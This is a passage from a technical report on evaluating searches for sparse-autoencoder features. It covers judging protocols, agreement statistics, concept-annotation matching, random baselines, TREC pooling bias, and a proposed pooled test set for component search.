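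4. Hide the label, the tool that returned the component and its rank. Shuffle the results of all tools together and mix in controls with known answers, as Tian and colleagues did. A judge who gives high grades to the texts of a random other feature is not reading carefully.

5. Have two people who know the subject judge each component independently, and keep both verdicts even if they later settle on one. For a large set, a language model can judge the remainder, provided that it comes from a different family than the model that wrote the labels and that people check a random sample from each grade.

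6. Report agreement separately for each query, and include a measure that irrelevant components can't inflate.

The choice of measure in the last step matters because relevant components are rare. Suppose two judges rate 100 components. Both call 4 relevant and 88 irrelevant, and on the other 8 they disagree, with each judge alone in calling 4 of them relevant. They agree on 92 per cent. Each judge calls 8 per cent relevant, so by chance they would agree on 0.08² + 0.92² = 0.853 of the components. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

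κ = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.46

*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.147. On the same verdicts it gives

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.147) / (1 − 0.147) ≈ 0.91

The overlap is 4 out of 12, or 33 per cent, close to the usual figure for documents. AC1 looks excellent mainly because the judges agree on so many irrelevant components, which don't affect recall. The overlap is the more useful warning because the denominator of recall is the number of relevant components, which is 4 if both judges have to agree and 12 if one is enough.

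An average can also hide which grades a judge gets wrong. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test collection of Brazilian Portuguese documents with several human annotators, breaks down model agreement by how much the annotators disagreed. Where the human grades ranged from 1 to 2, several models fell within that range more than 90 per cent of the time, but on a three-grade scale a model could do this by never giving a 0. The 437 pairs on which all the annotators agreed are a stricter test, and the models' accuracy on them varied with the grade. A report on component search should give the same breakdown, because a judge who is reliable on irrelevant components but erratic on relevant ones can still have a high overall score.

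## Experiments that match components to annotated concepts

Judging components one at a time is slow, and the verdicts depend on the judge. In another kind of experiment, people instead mark which inputs contain a concept, for example which photographs show a bird with a striped breast. The experimenter then runs every photograph through a model and its SAE, and scores each feature by how well its firing predicts the marks. This applies the firing test of relevance to a whole dictionary at once, without anyone having to read the features' labels.

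Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE features to annotated concepts in two collections of photographs. CUB contains birds, annotated for 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. COCO contains everyday scenes, annotated for 80 kinds of object. The SAEs had 128 to 4,096 features and were trained on the embeddings that two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, produce for these photographs.

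### Scoring one feature against an annotation

A feature counts as firing on an image if its activation is above zero. Its precision P is the share of the images it fires on that contain the concept. Its recall R is the share of the images containing the concept that it fires on. Both run over images here, not over components. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It is high only when P and R are both high. A more general version has a setting, β:

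Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1. With β below 1, precision counts for more.

The simplest method is one-to-one matching, which pairs each concept with the feature that has the highest F1. This underrates a dictionary that splits a concept across several features. Suppose 100 images contain a concept, feature A fires on 50 of them and nowhere else, and feature B fires only on the other 50. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so each has an F1 of 0.67. An image contains the concept exactly when A or B fires, so the two features together have an F1 of 1.0, but one-to-one matching gives the dictionary only 0.67.

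### Combining features

Klotz and colleagues therefore also match each concept to a small group of features. Their algorithm, fully-binary matching pursuit, works as follows:

1. List the images that contain the concept. At the start, all of them are uncovered.
2. Find the feature whose firing best predicts the uncovered images, as measured by Fβ.
3. Add it to the group. The group fires on an image if any of its members does (a logical OR).
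4. If the group's F1 against the full annotation has not improved, drop the new feature and stop.
5. Otherwise, take the images on which the new feature fires off the uncovered list and go back to step 2, until the group reaches a maximum size.

A dictionary's match score is the average F1 of these groups over all concepts. The paper's formula for this score shows AND, but the algorithm and the test with edited images described below both use OR.

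The choice of β in step 2 matters because the algorithm never removes a feature once it has picked it. If the example also had a feature C that fired on all 100 images and on 80 others, C would have an F1 of 0.71, higher than A or B alone. With β = 1, the algorithm would pick C first and stop at 0.71, because C already covers all 100 images. With β = 0.5, A would score 0.83 and C only 0.61, so the algorithm would pick A, then B, and reach 1.0. In the experiments on birds, scores with β = 1 likewise rose quickly and then stalled, while lower values of β needed larger groups but reached higher final scores. Klotz and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 and groups of up to three features, since scores level off after that.

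Choosing the features with the best individual F1 scores works much less well than using the algorithm, because those features tend to overlap. For one SAE on COCO, groups of ten features chosen that way scored 0.16 above an untrained baseline, while the algorithm's groups scored 0.40.

### What splitting and absorption do to the scores

Groups of features did better than single features for every type of SAE that Klotz and colleagues tested, so these SAEs often spread a concept over several features. When the algorithm could use up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten.

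Probing experiments on language models show the same effect. The experimenter picks the features whose activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a simple classifier on those features alone. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran two probing benchmarks on a Gemma 2 dictionary with 65,000 features. Going from one feature to five raised accuracy from 72 to 85 per cent on the benchmark with five datasets, but only from 76 to 80 per cent on the one with 113. The larger benchmark also fits its classifiers differently, but the contrast suggests that the accuracy lost to splitting varies a lot with the choice of concepts.

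Absorption is harder to see in a match score. Suppose a general feature fires on 80 of a concept's 100 images, and 20 specialised features have absorbed the rest, each firing on one image in the general feature's place. A group made up of the general feature and two specialised ones covers 82 images with no false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.90. The score is high even though the group leaves out 18 of the 21 relevant features, a missed-feature rate of 86 per cent.

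### How much of a match is luck

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches a concept by chance. If each random feature independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a certain F1 with a concept, the probability that at least one does is 12 per cent in a dictionary of 128 features and 98 per cent in one of 4,096.

Klotz and colleagues measured this effect with an SAE that had random weights and no training. Its match scores rose steadily with dictionary size, on both collections and with both image models. To correct for this, they subtract its score from that of the trained SAE:

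adjusted match score = trained score − untrained score

The trained and untrained SAEs must have the same size and go through the same matching procedure. Trained SAEs clearly outperformed the untrained one, but some existing measures of SAE quality did not show a clear advantage for training. One measure, based on how similar a feature's top images are, hardly changed without training. Another, based on how well an SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original embeddings, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

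Other baselines are much harder to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping one part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one variant, each feature's direction dᵢ stayed fixed. In another, the directions could move only slightly. In a third, the weights wᵢ that determine which inputs fire a feature stayed fixed.

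Probing on the single best feature was 72 per cent accurate with a fully trained SAE and 69 per cent accurate with a restricted SAE whose directions were random and frozen. Since guessing gives 50 per cent, the restricted SAE kept about 87 per cent of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. The gap was wider in a later layer, where the trained SAE reached 81 per cent and the best restricted variant 76 per cent. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons of this kind. Training the directions therefore helps, but less than one would expect if the best-matching feature usually had the direction that the model uses for the concept.

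These handicapped SAEs still learn a good deal, which probably explains why they come so much closer to a trained SAE than the wholly untrained one does. Scores also vary with the random seed. When Chanin repeated the five-dataset benchmark on a single dictionary with different seeds, two single runs would have had to differ by 0.035 to show a reliable difference. The gap between 72 and 69 per cent is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training seeds. On the 113-dataset benchmark, a difference of 0.004 is enough.

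Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, had a language model label the features, and tested the labels by fuzzing. In many settings the scores were close to those for trained models, particularly for larger models. The scores fell to about chance when each occurrence of a token received new random noise as its embedding.

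The features themselves differed, however. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A concept made up of particular words, such as the names of weekdays, is therefore a weak test of matching, because even a random model may have a feature for it. An annotation for sarcasm would be more informative.

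### Changing one thing in the picture

A feature can match an annotation for the wrong reason. Four top images for one feature that matched "sports ball" in COCO were all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. Klotz and colleagues tested for this with pairs of images that differ in one annotated concept. For birds, an image generator changed one attribute, such as a breast pattern from solid to spotted, and kept the bird, its pose and the background the same. For scenes, it removed one kind of object. 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scene images passed checks by a classifier and by people.

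The score uses the groups of features that the matching step found. For each pair, the group for the added attribute gets +1 if it starts firing after the edit, −1 if it stops, and 0 if nothing changes. The group for the removed attribute gets a mark in the same way. Then

paired-image score = average mark of "added" groups − average mark of "removed" groups

Suppose that in 100 edits from solid to spotted, the "spotted" group starts firing in 60 and stops in 5, an average change of 0.55. The "solid" group starts in 10 and stops in 40, an average change of −0.30. The score is 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85. The maximum is 2, or 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove things. The untrained SAE scored close to zero on both collections.

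The results depended on dictionary size and SAE type. The four types differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each image, BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number per image across a batch, JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one. The table gives the results with CLIP, with the untrained baseline subtracted from the match scores.

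| SAE type | Birds: size with the best match score | Birds: paired-image score | Scenes: paired-image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then drops sharply | falls in larger dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | 512 | follows the match score | falls in larger dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | 256 | follows the match score | rises up to 2,048, then levels off |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly level | falls only at 4,096 |

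On scenes, match scores rose with dictionary size for all four types before levelling off, even where the paired-image score fell. The two scores also diverged for TopK on birds. In these cases, a larger dictionary contained features that agreed better with the annotations but responded less reliably when the annotated thing changed. Across all the SAEs, the two scores rose and fell together on birds, but on scenes a group's match score was almost unrelated to its paired-image score. An auditor who chose a dictionary by match score alone could easily choose the wrong one. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

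That advice may not carry over to language models. With DINOv2, the paired-image scores fell much less, and on birds Matryoshka did best at the largest sizes. Two of the SAE types also got worse at reconstructing unseen bird photographs as they grew, which suggests they were overfitting a small dataset. Dictionaries for language models are hundreds of times larger, but they are also trained on far more data.

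Groups for attributes that the edit should have left alone also switched on or off, in 12 per cent of cases on scenes and 21 per cent on birds. Klotz and colleagues call these rates low, but the rate for birds seems high for a test meant to isolate a single change. Bad edits may account for some of it, since people in a blind recheck rejected 10.7 per cent of the bird pairs that the classifier had passed.

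### Dictionaries with a known answer

Even good annotations don't show which concepts the model itself uses, but in artificial data the experimenter chooses them. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, some of them in hierarchies where a specific feature can fire only if a general one does. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features and scored each SAE feature on how well it predicted the closest true feature.

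Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained directly on the known answers reached 0.974, so the information was there, but the SAEs didn't fully separate it. When more features could fire at once, recall rose and precision fell. The 0.88 is an average over the SAE's features, so a concept that no SAE feature resembles doesn't lower it. With 4,096 SAE features for 16,384 concepts, at least three quarters of the concepts have no feature of their own.

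Korznikov and colleagues measured how many true features SAEs miss, using synthetic data with 3,200 true features, most of them rare. They gave each SAE the same number of features. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common, while reconstructing about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. TopK lost its advantage on real activations, where its handicapped variants came about as close to its fully trained version as the other types' variants did to theirs.

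Chanin used artificial data to check the benchmarks. Probing did fairly well. For concepts at least partly within the dictionary's range, its scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. But probing with 16 features per concept can give a near-perfect score even when the directions match only moderately well. Accuracy on single true features was above 99 per cent for almost every trained SAE, while the average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

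Two benchmarks that switch features off did worse. One measures how much a classifier's bias shrinks after removing features linked to a misleading attribute. It ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, both benchmarks gave real SAEs lower scores as training went on. A removal test is not automatically better evidence than a correlation, and its result may depend on the number of features removed.

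### Removing and inserting a concept

Baker tested features by removal and insertion in SDXL-Turbo, an image generator. The queries were 20 kinds of object, including frogs, towers and the sea, and the dictionary had 5,120 features. ESSI, the method described earlier, used machine-drawn outlines to select a small set of features for each object. Baker then used the same set both to remove the object and to insert it. Earlier work had scored at most one of these two operations.

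For removal, the generator produced 1,000 pictures (20 objects in 50 styles) with the selected features pushed down. The score averages the share of the object's own pictures in which a classifier no longer recognised it and the share of all other pictures in which the classifier still recognised the right object. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. For insertion, the generator added the features' directions to the region of a different object, for example to put a human into a picture of a flame. The score is the change in the classifier's output for the wanted object, divided by the average change for the other 19. These are absolute changes, so a change in the wrong direction counts the same as one in the right direction.

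ESSI was compared with four other methods. SAeUron generates pictures with many combinations of feature count and edit strength, and keeps the best combination. CASL trains a new mapping from features to edits for every concept. Adaptive thresholding repeatedly trains a classifier and discards the least useful features. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best classifier that uses only a few features.

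The strength of an edit matters as well as the choice of features, so Baker set it in two ways. The first method sets the strength automatically, using classifiers on stored activations. The second generates pictures at several strengths and keeps the strength that best removes the object, which Baker then reused for insertion.

| Method | Removal, automatic | Removal, searched | Insertion, automatic | Insertion, searched | Operations per concept to select features |
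|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.99 | 2.64 | 27.8 trillion |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.48 | 2.52 | 27.8 trillion |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.86 | 1.88 | 27.9 trillion |
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.59 | 2.48 | 250,000 trillion |
| CASL (same layer) | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56,300 trillion |

SAeUron was best at removal either way. ESSI came second and had the highest insertion score of any combination. CASL hardly worked, but its original tests were on another generator and on faces, so this may not have been a fair trial.

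ESSI needs about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron to select features, and 2,000 times less than CASL, but only with automatic strengths. The search that raised ESSI's removal score to 0.911 takes another 30,600 trillion operations per concept, which cuts its advantage over SAeUron to about eightfold. The two probing methods use as little computation as ESSI, so the reduction comes from working on stored activations instead of generating pictures and has little to do with how ESSI ranks features.

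All these figures come from a single random seed, so the difference of 0.003 between ESSI and the two probing methods is too small to be meaningful, and even the larger gaps need to be replicated. The searched strengths also have an advantage because Baker tuned them on prompts with the same 50 styles as the final test. The choice of layer mattered too, since ESSI's searched removal score was between 0.71 and 0.85 at three other layers.

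The results for individual objects are better evidence of missed features than the averages are. For "sea", ESSI's removal score was 0.50 with the automatic strength and 0.88 with the searched one, so the selected features were adequate and the edit had been too weak. For "human", it was 0.51 with both, meaning the edit removed almost nothing. SAeUron scored 0.91 and 0.87 on the same concept with the same dictionary, so the dictionary evidently had features that could remove humans, and ESSI had probably missed some of them. Yet ESSI's features for "human" had the highest insertion score of the five methods. A successful insertion is poor evidence of high recall, because inserting a concept may take only one good feature, while removing it takes most of the features that carry it.

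### A ceiling for search

In all these experiments, the procedure that selects the features uses annotations of which inputs contain the concept, while a search tool has only the query. A match score therefore estimates how well a perfect search of the dictionary could do, which lets a tester separate the dictionary's failures from those of the search. Suppose that for striped breasts, a classifier on the raw embeddings reaches an F1 of 0.90, the best group of features reaches 0.70, and the features that a label search returns reach 0.50. The dictionary then accounts for 0.20 of the lost F1 and the search for another 0.20. In the experiments by Klotz and colleagues, every SAE scored well below a classifier on the raw embeddings, so the loss from the dictionary was substantial.

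The ceiling is approximate. A greedy algorithm can miss the best group, which makes the estimate too low. Choosing and scoring the group on the same images makes the estimate too high, though the untrained baseline corrects for part of this error.

It also exists only for concepts that someone has annotated, and it is only as good as the annotations. A group that matched "orange upperparts" found orange birds, but most were orange on the underside, so those images counted as errors under the annotations. For "purple underparts", none of the top four images was right, probably because the collection contains too few such birds for an SAE to learn from. A hidden objective is much harder to annotate than plumage, unless researchers planted it.

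Matching also doesn't count the relevant components. In the example with features A and B, suppose there is also a feature D that fires on exactly the same images as A. The algorithm never adds D, because D covers no new images. If a tester used A and B as the answer key, a search that returned only those two would get full recall, although it missed one of the three relevant features. A search that returned all three would lose precision, because D would count as a false hit. If an auditor removed only A and B from the model, D would still fire on half of the images that contain the concept.

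## Building a test set when most components go unjudged

Researchers can use annotated photographs to check which components match "striped breast", but not which match "deception". For most queries, people have to judge the components. At two minutes per component, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to judge a dictionary of 65,000 features for a single query. Researchers in document retrieval had the same problem when their collections became too large to judge in full. They adopted a shortcut called pooling, which has worked well on some collections and badly on others.

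### How pooling works

Pooling became standard at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of workshops that has compared search systems every year since 1992. It goes as follows:

1. Fix a collection of documents and a set of queries, usually about 50.
2. Have several search systems rank the documents for each query.
3. Merge the top results of these systems, typically the first 100 from each, into a pool.
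4. Have a judge mark every document in the pool as relevant or irrelevant.
5. Treat every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

This saves a lot of work. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) re-examines the TREC-8 collection of 1999, which has about 525,000 documents and 50 queries. The TREC-8 judges made 86,830 judgments, so for each query they judged about 1,700 documents, or a third of one per cent of the collection.

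The fifth step is false for some documents. How much harm it does depends on which relevant documents the pool misses.

### Reliable rankings, inflated recall

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, checked the early TREC collections by measuring how much each participating system's score would drop if it had not contributed to the pool. The test scores a system on all the judgments, deletes the relevant documents that only this system had added, and scores it again. The drop averaged 2.2 per cent on TREC-3 and 0.5 per cent on TREC-5, according to Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*. Replacing the judges changes scores by about as much.

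Zobel concluded that comparisons between systems were reliable, but that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents, so measured recall was too high. According to a summary slide from TREC, the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across queries.

A little arithmetic shows how both findings can be true. Let p be the share of the relevant items that the pool contains. If judges have seen everything a system returned, then

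measured recall = true recall / p

On any one query, p is the same for all such systems, so their ranking doesn't change. But if p is 0.6, a system that finds half of the relevant items appears to find 83 per cent. That error would mislead an auditor who wants to know how much a search missed.

TREC-8 shows how large the effect can be. For some of its rankings, called manual rankings, a person had reworked the query or judged results. Of the 4,728 known relevant documents, 1,131 had reached the pool only through manual rankings. Voorhees and colleagues rebuilt the pool with newer systems in place of the manual rankings and recovered fewer than 100 of those 1,131. The new pool was missing more than a fifth of the known relevant documents, but the order of the systems hardly changed. If a system had found 2,000 relevant documents, all among the roughly 3,700 that remained, its measured recall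 would be 54 per cent instead of 42.

### When one kind of document fills the pool

Buckley and colleagues found a collection whose pool had probably missed relevant documents containing few of the words in the query's title. The collection, AQUAINT, was built in 2005 and has about a million news articles. Its pool contained the top 55 results from each of 50 rankings, and its 50 queries came from an older collection half the size. For both collections, the researchers measured how often the title words occurred in the documents judged relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.588 in the older collection and 0.719 in AQUAINT, and the score was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 queries. Since both collections consist mostly of news, missed documents are the most likely explanation for the difference.

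This happens because most search systems put documents with the title words first, and a larger collection has more of these documents. If the pool stays the same depth, they fill it. Queries with few relevant documents were affected too.

The problem showed up in one unusual system, which built its queries from the relevant documents of the older collection and did not rely on the titles. Its performance was only average, but 405 of the 2,750 documents it added to the pool were relevant and had come from no other system. Without those 405, its mean average precision would have fallen by about a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202. This score rises when relevant documents come early in the ranking and falls when they are missing. The average drop across all the systems was only 3.2 per cent, so an average alone would have hidden the worst case.

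### A neural retriever that scored too low

*BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search systems, includes TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the coronavirus. Many systems had contributed to TREC-COVID's pool, but when *BEIR* tested newer systems on the collection, some returned many documents that no one had judged. The researchers then judged 980 of these unjudged query-document pairs, without knowing which system had returned each one, and recalculated the scores. The table shows five of the systems. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

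| System | Method | Top-ten results unjudged | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docT5query | keywords, with words added to each document | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| BM25 | keywords | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| ANCE | neural | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| DPR | neural | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |
| TAS-B | neural | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |

The neural systems here compare queries and documents as vectors, so they can find relevant documents that share no words with the query. One of these systems, ANCE, looked about as good as BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s, before the extra judgments and clearly better after them.

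Voorhees and colleagues ran a similar test on TREC-8 and got a different result. They added three neural systems, two keyword systems and 52 old rankings that the original pool had left out. Judges then read 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant. The new judgments barely changed the order of the 134 rankings (correlation above 0.99). The neural systems were not tuned for this collection and two of the three did worse than BM25, so a stronger one might have found more relevant documents.

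TREC-8 pooled the top 100 results from 71 rankings, including very good manual ones. TREC-COVID had a large and diverse set of systems, but its organisers had to work fast and could judge only shallow pools (Voorhees, 2020, *Building Reusable Test Collections*). A deep pool that includes good human searches can therefore stay fair to methods invented after it was built.

### The same bias among components

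No one appears to have measured pooling bias for components, but there is good reason to expect it. *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring features, ranks them by how similar their labels are to the query. A pool filled by tools like this favours components whose labels repeat or paraphrase the query's words. It leaves out neurons with no label, features with a wrong label, and features recognisable only by their effect on the output. All of these count as irrelevant under the fifth step of pooling.

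Suppose 50 components are relevant to "deception" and a pool built from label searches contains 30 of them. A label-based tool finds 25 relevant components, all in the pool. An activation-based tool returns 20 components, all relevant, but 12 are outside the pool.

| Judgments used | Label tool: recall | Activation tool: recall | Activation tool: precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-search pool (30 relevant) | 25/30 = 83% | 8/30 = 27% | 8/20 = 40% |
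| Same pool plus the activation tool's results (42 relevant) | 25/42 = 60% | 20/42 = 48% | 20/20 = 100% |
| All components (50 relevant) | 25/50 = 50% | 20/50 = 40% | 20/20 = 100% |

With the original pool, the label tool appears to have three times the recall of the activation tool, but it really has 1.25 times as much. The activation tool also appears to return mostly irrelevant components. Judging the 12 of its results that were missing from the pool corrects the recall ratio and the activation tool's precision, but both recall figures are still too high because 8 relevant components remain unknown.

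The size of a dictionary also matters, if crowding works as it does in documents. A tester who judged the same share of features as the TREC-8 judges did of documents would need about 215 judgments per query for a dictionary of 65,000 features, and about 110,000 for the largest Claude dictionary, which has 34 million. A first test set should therefore use a small dictionary.

### Pooling unlike methods

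The obvious remedy is to fill the pool using methods that fail for different reasons. These could include a label search and SemanticLens, from Dreyer and colleagues, which compares a query with a component's examples and needs no label. Other searches could rank components by activation on contrasting texts, by attribution, or by the words they promote in the output. The TREC-8 results suggest adding a person who may use any tool and investigate anything that looks promising. Five label searches with different embedding models would add much less, because they would all use the same labels.

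Drawing on varied systems doesn't guarantee a fair pool. The AQUAINT pool came from an unusually diverse set of systems, some with human help, and it was still biased, although the variety made the bias visible.

Move-to-front pooling can save effort by having judges concentrate on the methods that keep producing relevant results. A method moves to the front of the queue when it supplies a relevant item and drops back when it supplies an irrelevant one. Buckley and colleagues estimated that, with as many judgments as a pool 50 deep would need, this approach would recover 79 per cent of the relevant documents in the official pool while judging 48 per cent of its irrelevant ones. In *Power and Bias of Subset Pooling Strategies*, Cormack and Lynam (2007) found less bias with move-to-front pooling than with pooling to a fixed depth.

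Voorhees, however, shows how a related greedy method went wrong with a small budget. One query had 324 relevant documents, more than the average budget of 300 judgments per query. A single system had 98 relevant results in its top 100, and the judges spent so much effort on it that a third of the relevant documents they found came from that system. Voorhees concludes that the aim is an unbiased set of relevant items, which can mean finding fewer of them.

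### Leaving one method out

Zobel's test can be applied directly to components. In the example above, removing the 12 relevant components that only the activation tool contributed lowers that tool's recall from 48 to 27 per cent. A drop that large means the pool would have been unfair to this tool if it had been introduced after the pool was built, and it may be unfair to other new tools.

The test has to remove all closely related searches together, because if two activation searches return nearly the same components, removing one changes little. Buckley and colleagues therefore removed everything that only one research group had contributed. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) removed whole families of models from a set of 11 systems. Across four collections, this put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong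 order: 10 on TREC-COVID, 8 on a collection of financial questions, 1 on financial documents, and none on Natural Questions, where different families returned more of the same results.

A small drop is weaker evidence than a large one. Buckley and colleagues applied the test to a 2005 collection of 25 million web pages and found an average drop of only 3.9 per cent. But nearly all the systems in that pool emphasised title words, and on average a title word occurred in about 90 per cent of the documents judged relevant. Removing any one system changed little because the others had the same bias. If every method contributing to a component pool depends on labels, the drop could be just as small.

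### Scoring results that nobody has judged

Every score should at least come with the share of results that no one has judged. Tables of scores usually leave this out, so readers can't tell a bad result from an unjudged one. But *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of neural search, points out that a high share does not prove the score is unfair. In the TREC-COVID results, TAS-B had more than twice ANCE's share of unjudged results, but its score rose slightly less once those results were judged.

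A tester can also skip the unjudged items. One way is to delete them from the ranking and score what is left, which retrieval researchers call a condensed list. Another is to use bpref, which counts how often items judged irrelevant rank above items judged relevant. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues note in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* that condensed lists often overrate a system. In the example, deleting the activation tool's 12 unjudged results leaves 8, all relevant, so the condensed list gives a precision of 100 per cent. That is correct here, but if only 6 of the 12 were relevant, the true precision would be 70 per cent and the condensed list would still give 100.

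It is more honest to report bounds on precision. The activation tool's precision is between 40 per cent, if all 12 unjudged components are irrelevant, and 100 per cent, if all are relevant. Bounds on recall can be badly wrong because they leave relevant components that no tool returned out of the denominator. In the example, the label tool has no unjudged relevant hits, so if its other results are judged too, its lower and upper bounds are both 83 per cent, but its true recall is 50 per cent. Fröbe and colleagues show that simple bounds can also miss the true value of the score used in the TREC-COVID table.

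Their own method randomly assigns relevance to the unjudged items at the rates found among the judged ones, and repeats this 1,000 times to get a range of plausible scores. It gives more accurate estimates than condensed lists, but it assumes that unjudged items resemble judged ones, which was only roughly true of the collections they tested. On TREC-COVID, 25 per cent of the unjudged documents were relevant, compared with 37 per cent of the pool. On an older news collection where they simulated missing judgments, the figures were 4 and 20 per cent.

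*Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* (Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) used existing judgments to build a less biased set automatically. Evaluating with this set was more accurate than using bpref, especially when the existing judgments were numerous but strongly biased against some systems.

The most dependable solution is to judge the missing results. Nelson and colleagues have a language model judge the pool, and the same model then judges any new documents a later system returns. This removed all 19 wrong orderings, as it had to, because those errors came from leaving the documents unjudged. Sharing judgments across the 11 systems also saved about two thirds of the work.

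The resulting recall figures are less trustworthy, as they were 17 to 39 per cent lower than those from human judgments. This happened because the model labelled more documents relevant than people did. The drop was similar for all systems, so it affected their ranking less.

*Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) also uses a language model to fill in missing judgments, but keeps the existing human ones. With components, this mixture would favour new tools if the model were more lenient than the human judges, because the model would judge mainly the new tools' results. Having the model rejudge a sample of the components that people have already judged would show whether it is more lenient.

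### Sampling with known probabilities

All these remedies start from what the search methods returned, but random sampling can reach further down the rankings. In the stratified version that Voorhees describes, the tester divides the rankings into bands, judges a larger share of the top band than of the lower ones, and records the probability of selection in each. A relevant item that had a 1 in 20 chance of selection then counts as 20.

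The weights let the tester correct for uneven sampling, but the estimates can be very uncertain. According to Voorhees, their quality varies widely with the sampling plan. Fröbe and colleagues point out that a new system may also return items with no defined sampling probability, because they were not in any of the original rankings. For components, the tester can easily fix this by treating everything outside the rankings as one more band and sampling from that too. But relevant components will be extremely rare there, so a small sample will usually contain none.

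### What exists, and what to build

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test set with fixed queries and judged components pooled from several search methods. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and sorted their evidence under four headings: whether SAEs recover the right structure, whether features have clear meanings, whether explanations match the model's real computations, and whether features are useful. None of these headings covers how completely a search finds the relevant features. They write that a search for a feature may fail because of the chosen representation, the dictionary's constraints, the training data or the encoding procedure. A test set would let researchers also check whether the feature exists but the search missed it.

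None of the closest resources is a complete test set. The 722 human-labelled features that McCann reanalysed are the largest public set of their kind, but they came from a study of circuits and include no queries and no components judged irrelevant, so they can't be used to measure precision. Klotz and colleagues have queries in the form of annotated concepts, and Baker has 20 named objects, but neither judges the relevance of individual components.

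A usable test set could look like this:

1. Choose one language-model dictionary of about 65,000 features, and freeze its labels and the texts used to record activations. Otherwise a tool's score could change because someone had relabelled the features.

2. Write 60 queries without looking at the labels. Give each one a short text, a set of passages with and without the concept, a prompt that involves it and a statement of purpose, so that every kind of search can run. Include rare concepts and concepts that matter mainly for the output. Cormack and Lynam found that, for the same effort, many queries with shallow pools distinguish systems better than a few queries with deep ones.

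3. For ten of the queries, use concepts that a program can check, such as words that start with "S". Running a fixed firing test on the whole dictionary then gives a complete answer key for that test, and comparing it with the pool gives a direct estimate of p. These concepts are probably easier to search for than deception, so p may be lower on the other 50.

4. Run six unlike searches: by label, by examples, by activation, by attribution, by output, and by a person with free choice of tools. Judge the top 30 from each, plus a random sample from further down. The sizes below are guesses that a pilot on a few queries could correct.

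| Part of the dictionary | Components per query | Judged | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 30 of any search | about 130 | all 130 | 1 |
| Otherwise in ranks 31 to 300 of any search | about 1,200 | 40 | 1 in 30 |
| Everything else | about 64,000 | 30 | about 1 in 2,100 |

5. Judge each component under the protocol described earlier. This comes to 200 components per query and 12,000 in all. With two judges at two minutes per component, it would take 800 hours of work.

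6. Deepen the pool for queries that turn out to have many relevant components. Voorhees describes a rule that one TREC track used, which was to go on until the judgments outnumbered twice the estimated relevant documents plus 100. A query with 20 relevant components would need more than 140 judgments, and one with 80 would need more than 260.

7. Leave out each kind of search in turn, and report the largest drop as well as the average. Also compare how similar the query is to the labels of the relevant components that each search found. If label search contributes most of them and they all paraphrase the query, the pool may have the same fault as AQUAINT.

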